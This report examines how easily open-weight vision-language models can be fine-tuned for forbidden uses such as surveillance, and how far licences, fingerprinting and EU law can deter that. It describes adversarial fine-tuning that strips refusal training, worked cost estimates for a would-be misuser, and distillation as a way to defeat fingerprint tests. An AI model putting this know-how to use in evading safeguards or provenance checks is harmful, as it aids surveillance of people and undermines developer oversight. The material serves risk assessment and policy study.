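# How hard it is to repurpose an open specialised vision-language model for a prohibited use

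## What a specialised vision-language model is and how fine-tuning changes it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match. In the introductory textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), Vo lists the usual tasks: describing a picture, answering questions about it, finding the image that fits a description, and following an instruction that refers to a scene. A specialised VLM is made for one domain or task, such as satellite images, medical scans or factory inspection. Many developers publish the weights of their specialised models, the millions or billions of learned numbers that make up each model, so that anyone can download and run them. They often list forbidden uses, such as surveillance or identifying people.

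Someone who wants to use such a model for a prohibited purpose may find that it does the task badly or not at all, and would then have to train it further. How hard that is depends on what the model already contains and how further training changes it.

### Two ways of joining pictures to words

The first kind of VLM matches images with text, and its best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. One encoder handles images and the other handles text. Both produce lists of the same length, so a photograph and a sentence become two points in one space. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs,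 which can form N × N combinations, but only N of these match an image with its own text. Training raises the similarity of those N pairs, measured by the angle between the two lists, and lowers that of the other N² − N. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs produce a little over a billion combinations per step.

To sort pictures with the finished model, a user types the candidate categories as text and takes the one nearest to each picture, with no further training. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP equalled an older network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled examples, without using any of those examples. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on more than thirty datasets, including ones for reading text in images, recognising actions in video and guessing where a photo was taken. Because the user supplies the categories, a matching model has no fixed list of uses.

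The second kind of model writes answers to questions about a picture. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early open one, LLaVA, built largely from existing parts. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connector, which in LLaVA is a single matrix, converts each list into the form that the language model uses internally for words. The language model (Vicuna, also open) then takes the converted picture and the user's question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

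Liu and colleagues trained the combined model in two stages. First they adjusted only the connector, using 595,000 captioned images. Then they adjusted the connector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with good answers, leaving the image encoder unchanged. GPT-4 generated these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

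### How a general model becomes a specialist

Researchers used to build a satellite-image model from scratch, on a small dataset, for one task. *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (Weng, Pang and Xia, 2025) notes that a model that could caption an image might fail to answer a question about it. Researchers now start with broad pre-training and adapt the model, according to the survey. To match images with text, they apply CLIP's method to satellite images or adapt CLIP itself. To answer questions, they join an existing image encoder to an existing language model, as in LLaVA, and train the result on questions about aerial scenes.

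Google's medical model MedGemma shows that a specialised model can keep most of the original model's general abilities. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), by Google Research and Google DeepMind, the developers began with Gemma 3, an open general-purpose model, and first trained its image encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. Those pairs made up 2% of the training mix by weight, and the encoder's original general data made up the rest. In the next stage, which trained the language model to work with the altered encoder, medical images made up 10% of the mix by weight. MedGemma did much better than Gemma 3 on chest X-rays and skin conditions, and only slightly worse on general tests.

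Not every specialised model keeps this much of its general ability. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained a successor of LLaVA on five narrow skills in a row (bird species, counting, medical questions, reading text, telling the time) with no general data mixed in. When they trained the whole model, its average score on eight general tests fell by 27.4 points from 76.4. When they trained only the attention layers, the parts of the language model that select and combine pieces of the input, the average fell by 0.6 points, and the model still learned most of the new skills. Two other models followed the same pattern, though one of them lost 7.7 points even with attention-only training.

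Some of this loss is less serious than it looks. After heavy training on counting, one version described a picture as "There are 2 photos in the photo", although it could still recognise the objects in it. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's general scores fell as its tendency to produce numbers grew, and partly recovered when they next trained it on another skill. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on a balanced mixture that includes general data lets a model learn fine distinctions and keep its general abilities.

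A reasonable default is therefore to assume that a specialised model keeps most of its general visual ability. This may be wrong if the developer tuned every part of the model on narrow data. Even then, some of the ability may come back with further training, which a person repurposing the model would be doing anyway.

### Fine-tuning, step by step

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. If the aim is to recognise faults in X-ray images of welds, each example consists of an image, a question and the right answer, such as "porosity" (gas bubbles in the metal).

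The training program shows the model an image and a question, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes an error, called the loss, from the probability p that the model gave to the correct token:

loss = −log p

The loss is about 1.39 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.25, and about 0.11 if it gave it 0.9. For longer answers, the program averages the loss over the tokens.

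Next the program calculates, for every weight it may change, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Together these values form the gradient. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next few examples. After enough passes over the training set, the model gives the right answers a high probability. The person training it then tests it on new images, because a model can reach zero loss by memorising the training examples.

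The fine-tuning loop doesn't depend on what the examples are about, so the same program will fit a model to bird species, welds or a use that the developer forbids. Only the set of examples changes, and somebody has to find, select, label and check them. This work is called data curation.

### LoRA: training a small addition

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, because the program must store several extra numbers for each weight it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may change all d × k entries. LoRA leaves W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

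W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. Whoever does the training chooses the rank r, which is small. Training changes only A and B, so it adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk.

With d = k = 2048 and r = 16, LoRA trains 16 × (2048 + 2048) = 65,536 numbers, about 1.6% of the 2048 × 2048 = 4,194,304 in the full matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

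BA can alter W along only r independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can alter it in any way. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs few directions. On GPT-3, whose matrices are up to 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, the file that stored the adaptation shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

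*LoRA Without Regret*, a later study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It fell behind once the dataset held more information than the added matrices could store. That limit hardly matters to someone with a few hundred images.

After training, the user can permanently add BA to W, which gives an ordinary model with the same size and speed as the original.

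### A case with two dozen images

In *Answer-Conditioned Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Few-Shot Industrial Vision with Small VLMs*, Rao (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open VLM with 3.8 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, to four inspection tasks. Using LoRA at rank 16, Rao trained 37.2 million parameters, or 0.98% of the total. Each task used between 18 and 30 labelled images. The concrete inspection task had nine grades, with two images of each.

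Rao trained the model once on images and labels alone, and once with short explanations added. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, wrote the explanations. It received each image with the correct label and described the visible features that justified that label. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on separate test images. The guessing column is one divided by the number of categories.

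| Task | Training images | Guessing | Before training | Labels only | Labels and explanations | GPT-4.1 with reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete grading | 18 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 29.6 |
| Steel surface defects | 30 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 63.6 | 66.4 | 91.1 |
| Steel microstructure | 30 | 20.0 | 60.8 | 64.4 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| Weld defects | 24 | 25.0 | 30.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 65.0 |

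On three of the four tasks, the untrained model did little better than chance, and training on a couple of dozen images made it right most of the time. On the fourth, it was already fairly good, and training on labels alone added less than four points. Rao counts the trained model as beating GPT-4.1 on three of the four tasks, but by these figures it did so on two, since GPT-4.1 also leads on steel microstructure. The whole process took less than two hours per task on one graphics processor that rents for about a dollar an hour.

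Twenty-four images are far too few to teach a model basic visual recognition. Most likely the small model could already tell scattered round spots from a continuous dark line, and the training taught it which of the two to call porosity. This fits a finding by Yu and colleagues that in specialised domains such as satellite imagery, general VLMs struggle mainly with knowing what things mean, and less with telling images apart. A task could need far more images if the model hasn't already learned to distinguish the relevant visual features, perhaps because the developer filtered the relevant material out of its training data.

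The result also has limits. The weld model was still wrong on a quarter of the test images, and it caught only about half of the cracks, which are presumably the fault a factory most wants to catch. The test was also tidier than a real production line, because the images came from the same research collections as the training images and every one belonged to a category on a short fixed list.

The computing was easier than preparing good training data. When Rao used shorter descriptions of the steel defects during training, accuracy fell by 18.1 points. When another large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled and explained the concrete images without being given the right answers, it was mostly wrong, and the small model trained on its output scored 17.8 points below the one trained on correct labels alone. The method needs very few examples, but someone has to know the right answers for them.

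### What publishing the weights gives up

Rao needed nothing from Alibaba except the downloaded files. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access can log requests, block a customer, and change or withdraw the model for everybody at once. A company that publishes its weights gives up these powers over the published copy.

Once a developer releases a model's files for download, it can no longer recall them. Each download is a complete working copy, so if the developer later removes the files from its page, existing copies still work and their owners can upload them elsewhere. Releasing a corrected version does not replace the copies people already have. The developer also can't monitor how the model is used, because it can run on a machine with no connection to the developer. The developer may learn how many people downloaded the files, but not what they did with them.

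The developer also loses control over changes to the model. Users can alter any weight with the methods above, including the weights that carry the effects of refusal training, which makes a model decline certain requests even though it may be able to fulfil them. One person can train a LoRA addition and share it as a small file, which anyone with the original model can apply without repeating the training.

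A developer can delay publishing a model's weights but cannot take them back afterwards, so it has to judge beforehand what strangers might do with the model, including with techniques that nobody has invented yet. Radford and colleagues released CLIP's weights in early 2021. The fine-tuning method LoRA appeared a few months later, and within about two years of CLIP's release, Liu and colleagues had used its image encoder as the front end of a chatbot.

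## The argument that further work stands in the way of misuse

Some developers respond to worries about publishing weights by arguing that their model would be a poor tool for the uses they forbid. Anyone who wanted to use it for surveillance, for example, would have to collect more data and train it further. If most people who might misuse the model would never do this work, publishing it does little harm, even though the developer can't take it back.

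This argument is reasonable and sometimes right, but it assumes more than it seems to, and developers tend to make it in a sentence or two near the end of a paper.

### What developers have written

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on surveillance in the paper that introduced it. They took 515 images from 12 outdoor camera sequences and gave CLIP at least six captions to choose from, describing scenes such as an empty car park or a school campus. CLIP picked the right one 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right (a red car in the car park instead of a white one), accuracy fell to 51.1%. When CLIP had to decide whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in a corner, it did little better than chance. It also correctly named the person in 59.2% of celebrity photographs when choosing among 100 names, and in 43.3% when choosing among 1,000, although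 nobody had trained it specifically to recognise faces.

Radford and colleagues thought CLIP had little appeal for popular surveillance tasks such as face recognition, because large datasets and better purpose-built models already existed. For niche kinds of surveillance, however, their view was close to the opposite of the argument from effort. They warned that CLIP, which "removes the need for training data", could make such surveillance possible where no dataset or model existed, and lower the skill needed to build it.

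Zellers, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *MERLOT Reserve*, came closer to making that argument. Their model learned from the images, sound and speech of 20 million YouTube videos. They suspected, though they said they couldn't prove it, that it would do poorly on surveillance footage, because most such footage shows nothing of interest, while the clips that reach YouTube tend to show something happening, like a car crashing into a house. They wrote that adapting the model might be "out-of-scope at least for low-skill actors". They added that research of this kind might enable large actors to do it, and that technical measures alone might not prevent that.

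They also measured how well the model recognised people. With 120 celebrities to choose from, it named the right one less than 11% of the time, whether it had a photograph, a voice or both. CLIP scored 86% from photographs. This is good evidence that the model hadn't memorised many faces, but weak evidence about how quickly it could learn them, because fine-tuning it on labelled photographs would supply the knowledge it lacked.

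Zellers and colleagues conceded that their model would help a bad actor produce fake content more than training one from scratch would. They didn't say the same about surveillance, but it seems to hold there too. After fine-tuning on 600 kinds of activity, the larger version of the model identified the right one in 89.4% of short clips from the images alone. That makes it a useful starting point for monitoring what people are doing.

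*Instance-Level Composed Image Retrieval* (Psomas, Retsinas and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set called i-CIR, not a model. Each test combines a photograph of a particular object with a few words, such as a Greek temple and "at sunset", and the task is to find pictures of that temple at sunset. The same techniques could trace somebody's car or home, so the team pixelated faces and removed number plates where they found them. They argue that a model evaluated on i-CIR can't do surveillance without further training on sensitive data, which their licence forbids.

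They then list ways round this. Someone could take a technique that works well on i-CIR and fine-tune a model on faces or number plates, and "a determined adversary could ignore license terms". Someone could also follow a person through a belonging, such as a rare handbag or a laptop with an unusual sticker. This last risk undercuts their claim about training, because tracing a handbag takes no face data and their own search method takes no training. That method outscored nine earlier ones on i-CIR, but at about 32 points out of 100 it is far from reliable. It runs on the same size of CLIP that could already name many of the celebrities.

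### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The released model does the prohibited task badly.
2. Doing the task well would take new data and further training.
3. That work costs more than the actors of concern can or will spend.
4. Those actors have no cheaper route to the same result.

Therefore, releasing the model adds little risk.

The argument covers only tasks that the model can't do well, not tasks that it merely refuses.

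Premise 4 only needs to rule out easier routes that go through the released model. If a stranger has already adapted the model and posted the result online, people with no skill can download it, and the argument fails. If the easier route is a ready-made face-recognition program unrelated to the release, the release still adds little risk, but that is because anyone who wants to identify faces will use the other program, not because adapting the model takes effort.

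Radford and colleagues said that CLIP had little appeal for face recognition because ready-made programs were already available. A developer can't comfortably combine that defence with the argument that misuse would take further work, because the datasets that make those programs good also make a released model easy to adapt.

### Does the model do the task badly?

To refute premise 1, someone has to run the released model on the prohibited task and find that it performs well enough for the purpose. The performance needed varies greatly between purposes. CLIP's 91.8% accuracy on whole scenes would be enough to sort footage by type of place, but its performance on small details would be useless for spotting an intruder.

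In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tried using four open general-purpose VLMs, each with about seven billion parameters, to help police get through recorded footage. They did not train the models further. They took one frame per second from 950 crime videos and asked a yes-or-no question about each frame, such as whether it showed fighting. The model they ranked best, a larger model from the same Qwen family as the one Rao adapted to factory inspection, flagged at least one frame in 66.9% of the crime videos. On ordinary footage, it raised a flag in 1.5% of the checks. It processed the crime videos in about 15% of the time it would take to watch them.

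The same model's results are much worse on individual frames. On 5,909 frames that the researchers labelled by hand, it detected only 25.4% of those that showed the relevant activity and wrongly flagged 6.4% of the rest. InstructBLIP, another of the four models, detected 94.7% but also flagged 82% of the irrelevant frames.

Premise 1 holds for these models if the user must not miss an incident. It probably doesn't hold if the user has a thousand hours of recordings and wants a list of places to start looking, since an incident that lasts half a minute gives the model about thirty chances to detect it. The test somewhat favoured the models, because the researchers already knew which crime each video contained and asked only about that one, and the 66.9% includes videos in which the model flagged the wrong frame. Even so, the models showed considerable surveillance ability with no further training.

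### Does it need new data and training?

Premise 2 fails if someone can get good results with existing data and very little training. Radford and colleagues did this with FairFace, an existing collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age. Without further training, CLIP chose the right racial category for only 58.3% of white faces, compared with 91.3% of other faces. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on the output of CLIP's image encoder, without changing CLIP itself. Accuracy on white faces rose to 93.4%. The encoder was already extracting the necessary information, but someone who tested CLIP only on white faces and without this extra training would have thought it poor at the task.

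Training doesn't always go so well. In an experiment in *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (2025), LoRA training on surveillance material raised the average score of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2.60 to 2.74. It made little difference to scores on questions about detecting and classifying unusual events, which presumably matter most to whoever is watching. Rao achieved a much larger gain with a model of the same type and size, but on tidy images with a short list of possible answers. Surveillance video is often long, blurry and uneventful, much as Zellers and colleagues expected. For tasks like this, premise 2 looks sound, and even a purpose-made dataset may not be enough.

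### What the work costs, and whom it stops

Premise 3 is about effort, which here means everything a person must spend to get from the downloaded files to a working system:

effort = data acquisition + labelling + computing + skilled time + testing + deployment

Testing shows whether the system works on images outside the training set. Deployment means connecting it to real cameras or photographs and keeping it running. For a small model, computing is often the smallest part of the work.

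Effort of any size is friction, meaning that it adds cost or delay to a misuse but may not prevent it. It becomes a barrier when it is large enough that a particular class of actors gives up or fails, so anyone who calls it a barrier needs to name that class.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest a way to quantify this. Their example is an assistant that a company runs on its own servers, but the idea also applies to open weights. They draw one curve for a novice's chance of success after a given amount of time, and another for how much time novices are willing to spend. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. A safeguard increases the time needed to reach the same chance of success, which lowers the risk because some people give up first.

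Suppose that a forbidden use of a small VLM would cost an outsider the following amounts. The figures are invented.

| Component | No suitable dataset exists | A labelled dataset is public |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | $6,000 | $0 |
| Labelling | $4,000 | $0 |
| Computing | $200 | $200 |
| Skilled time at $80 an hour | $24,000 (300 hours) | $8,000 (100 hours) |
| Testing | $5,000 | $5,000 |
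| Deployment | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Total | $47,200 | $21,200 |

If no dataset exists, a novice with $30,000 can't afford the project. The work would only slow down a company with $500,000, since it would take less than a tenth of the budget. A programmer who can do the skilled work alone needs only $23,200 in cash and 300 free hours, so the novice's budget would be enough.

The last column is more worrying for a developer. If somebody publishes a suitable dataset, the total drops to $21,200, which the novice can also afford. Premise 3 can therefore be true on the day of release and false a year later, even if the model hasn't changed and its developer had no control over the dataset's publication.

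*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) contains a general form of premise 3, that relatively few people have the talent and computing power to run and modify highly capable models. It also gives the obvious reply, that fine-tuning an existing model to make it dangerous costs far less than building one.

How much protection remains after that reply depends largely on the model's size. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that the largest open models still take substantial computing and expertise to fine-tune. They conclude that the risk from fine-tuning those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. A specialised VLM with a few billion parameters has much less of this protection. The remaining barrier is mostly the cost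 of data and skilled time, which varies enormously between tasks.

### When one person does the work for everyone

So far the example has assumed that each actor does all the work of repurposing the model. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users, who run whatever they can download; skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine; professional teams; and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any single group. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then run it without modifying anything.

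The same applies to an ability that someone has added. In the example above, if the programmer shares the finished LoRA file, the novice no longer has to pay for data, labelling or training, which make up most of the $47,200. An adapted copy on a public website, or a person selling one, would refute premise 4. It would also show that premise 3 was based on the wrong person's costs, because the relevant effort is that of the most capable person who is willing to share.

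### Doing the work to see what comes out

A developer can check much of this before release by acting as the adversary, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, its open-weight language models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether adversaries could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. "High" is OpenAI's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm. The card also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

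In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Training substantially raised many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The fine-tuned model still did worse on three of OpenAI's four biology tests than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. On most of the tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

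This procedure doesn't rely on premise 3, because it assumes that the adversary does the work and assesses how bad the result would be. It therefore requires no guesses about adversaries' resources or motivation. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open models in general the same way, by what a well-resourced actor could get out of them through fine-tuning. Premise 3 keeps some force for novices, since Wallace and colleagues thought that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice was likely to have.

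The comparison with other open models also has a weakness, which is that its baseline changes with every release. It measures marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable by itself.

The developer of a small specialised VLM could run a test like OpenAI's for far less money. At Rao's prices, the computing for one attempt at a forbidden task costs less than two dollars. Gathering the data would cost more, but the developer would then know how much work it takes. Zellers and colleagues wrote that adapting their model might be too much work for low-skill actors, but they did not estimate how many hours or videos it would take.

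## What a licence or a statement of intended use can prevent

Many developers forbid the uses they worry about, as the i-CIR team did in its licence. A licence doesn't make a model harder to repurpose, because everyone downloads the same files and needs the same data, computing and skill whether or not they obey the terms. A prohibition can only affect whether someone is willing to start, which depends on who could enforce it and what someone could lose by breaking it.

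### Four kinds of prohibition

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, saying what the model is for and often which uses are out of scope. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that a card is not an enforceable contract and that licences don't generally refer to it. A licence may even allow a use that the card puts out of scope. In the card for Phi-2, a small language model, Microsoft put production use without evaluation outside the project's scope, but it released the model under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

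A licence gives people permission to copy, change and share the model, and a responsible AI licence makes that permission conditional on how they use it. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose licence forbids using it to predict whether somebody will commit a crime. If a user breaks such a condition, the developer can ask a court to order the user to stop or to award damages.

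It is less clear that the developer would win. No court has settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think it probably doesn't, because copyright requires a human author. Klyman also reports an argument that a developer can't sue people who received the model from another user.

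An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses, often published on the developer's website. It binds people if the licence or the terms of service include it, as Meta's licence for its Llama language models does. A standalone policy is much weaker. Chae and colleagues explain that users must agree to it or at least have proper notice of it, and that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The policy may also contradict the licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants broad rights without conditions on use. The Qwen model cards don't mention the policy.

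A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to anything.

| Prohibition | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Technical work it adds for someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope list in a model card | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| Licence clause | People who take the model under that licence, if a court upholds it | The developer, in court | None |
| Acceptable use policy | The same people, if the licence or terms include it; otherwise probably nobody | The developer, in court | None |
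| Legal prohibition | Everyone within the law's scope | Public authorities | None |

### How many models carry restrictions

Licences that restrict use have spread quickly. McDuff and colleagues counted about 40,000 repositories (project pages, most of them holding a model) under responsible AI licences by the end of 2023. In January 2024, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, had 41,700 repositories under one family of these licences and 3,566 under the licence of Meta's Llama 2, together about a quarter of the models in the count. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 114,797 models under such licences by April 2025, more than double the January 2024 total and 19% of the models whose licences they could tabulate.

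Most popular models have no restrictions on use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. The licence was permissive for 61.4% of the models, so their developers have no licence term to enforce against a harmful use.

The policies that do exist vary widely. Klyman collected policies from 30 developers, 12 of which publish the weights of their main model, and found 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only seven prohibited surveillance. Google banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent, while the Allen Institute for AI specifically prohibited military surveillance. Developers of open models forbade slightly more uses on average than developers of closed ones (24.5 against 20). Klyman suggests that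 this may be partly because a developer has little to lose from a long list that it can't enforce against individual users.

Model documentation also offers little advice on dealing with misuse. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) started with 2,347 model cards and similar files and analysed the 265 distinct ones that discussed ethics. These described risks and restricted uses, but advice on reducing the risks was scarce and rarely concrete. The typical model card presumably contains even less, since the analysis excluded files that didn't discuss ethics. Listing surveillance as out of scope does little to help readers judge the risk if the developer doesn't report how well the model can do it.

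### How restrictions get lost

Many restrictive licences require anyone who shares a derived model to pass the restrictions on. Google's terms for its open Gemma models, for example, require them to include a copy of the agreement. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become less restrictive from a model to the versions derived from it, even where this may breach the original terms.

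Licence restrictions are lost more often when somebody builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each leading from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face and then to an application on GitHub. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, a category that includes responsible AI licences, the application kept that type of licence in only 4.2% of cases and was labelled with a permissive one in 77.9%. StarCoder, a model for writing program code, has a licence with use restrictions, but of the 321 applications built on it that declared a licence, 314 declared a different type.

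These figures come from licence labels, so they don't prove 314 breaches. An application's code can have a different licence as long as its developer includes the model's original terms, a requirement that Jewitt and colleagues describe in their earlier study. In some of the 314 cases, the developer may have included those terms in a file that the label doesn't reflect.

Even so, a company that adopts one of these applications will probably see a permissive licence label and no prohibition. This matters most for the users on whom a licence works best, those who would have obeyed a ban on surveillance if they had known about it. A court may also be reluctant to enforce terms that the company never had a chance to read.

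### The Llama case

In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, who did not fear legal action from Meta, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of its Llama model into a military assistant called ChatBIT (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned the model for dialogue and question answering on military subjects, and planned to use it for intelligence analysis and later for strategic planning and command decisions.

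Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage. The company said that any use by the army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and that it took measures to prevent misuse. Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways of enforcing its terms because the models were public. Meta's licence includes the policy, so the ban was already about the strongest that a developer can write on its own.

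The ChatBIT researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens in a model's original training, and questioned what it could have achieved. Fine-tuning needs far less data than that, as LLaVA showed, but her doubt is still reasonable because nobody outside the project seems to have tested the result. The researchers reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this, and Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities or whether anyone had put it into service.

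The ChatBIT case is good evidence about what a licence can prevent, but not about how hard it would be to give a vision-language model a military skill, because ChatBIT handled text only. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer who had used Llama 2 to work on electronic warfare, and another on using Llama to help police process large amounts of data.

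### How a developer could detect a breach

ChatBIT's makers described it in a paper, so nobody had to detect it. A developer who suspects an undisclosed use would first need to show that the user's system contains the developer's model. One way is fingerprinting, which involves sending the system specially prepared inputs and examining its answers.

Repurposing a model defeats most fingerprints, which identify a copy by checking whether it gives the same answers as the original. A typical vision model consists of a large backbone, which extracts features from an image, and a small head, which turns these features into an answer. A person can keep the backbone, attach a new head and train the result for another task. If the original model named the main object in a picture and the new one draws boxes around every object, the owner can no longer compare their answers.

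*UniReFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that gets round this. The owner divides 100 images into ten groups of ten and picks a few kinds of object at random for each group. A program then makes small changes to the images until the protected model detects the chosen objects in every image of the group, whether or not they are there. It also chooses the changes so that independently trained models give scattered answers.

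Later the owner sends the images to the suspect model and reduces each answer, whatever its format, to a list of the kinds of object detected. For any two images in a group, the owner calculates

similarity = 1 − JSD / ln 2

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two lists are identical and ln 2 if they have nothing in common. The average over all pairs and groups is the model's score. A high score suggests that the suspect model comes from the protected one, because an unrelated model would have no reason to give matching answers within each group.

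Geng and colleagues tested this on 18 combinations of dataset, original task and new task, each with 50 repurposed models and 50 independent ones. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen repurposed model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The result was above 0.8 in all 18 cases and at least 0.97 in 13 of them. It fell as low as 0.735 when the adversary also removed some of the model's weights, known as pruning.

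Knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, was harder to detect. On the three image-classification tests, it lowered the fingerprint result to between 0.44 and 0.56, no better than guessing. Distillation takes more work than attaching a new head, but it is well known and would be an obvious choice for someone who expects a fingerprint test.

The method may also work less well on VLMs repurposed for prohibited uses. Geng and colleagues tested small vision models, not VLMs, and the original and repurposed models all recognised the same kinds of object. A prohibited use will often involve recognising new kinds, such as particular people's faces, which might leave the owner with little to compare.

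Even a perfect fingerprint would only show where a model came from. That may be enough for a stolen model, which is the case Geng and colleagues had in mind. Anyone is allowed to adapt an openly published model, so its developer would also have to prove that the user was doing something forbidden with it. To run the test, the developer has to know that the suspect system exists and be able to send it images, which is unlikely if an army or a police force runs it on a closed network. The test also comes after the system has been built, and a successful result doesn't remove the weights from the user's computers.

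### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. According to the AI-governance company Modulos, these include scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, recognising people's emotions at work or in education, and inferring sensitive traits such as race or religion from biometric data. With narrow exceptions, the police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time. Someone who used CLIP to sort members of the public by race, as Radford and colleagues did with research photographs, could well break these rules. But the list is narrower than many developers' policies and contains no general ban on surveillance.

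The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover these practices. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), under which the exemption ends when somebody puts a system on the market or into service and it falls under Article 5, which contains the bans. A company therefore can't avoid a ban by building its system from an open model or releasing it under an open licence. The Act also applies to providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used there, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

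The AI Act's newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

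A VLM that only reads images and answers in text can't produce such material, but the ban is still relevant because of how it treats developers whose systems other people misuse. According to Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the ban, it applies to a provider if they intend the system for the banned purpose, or if the banned output is foreseeable and reproducible and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The recital lists usage restrictions as a possible safeguard, along with refusal training and filters, but the safeguards must demonstrably prevent the misuse or make it sufficiently less likely. A licence clause alone would be unlikely to meet that standard.

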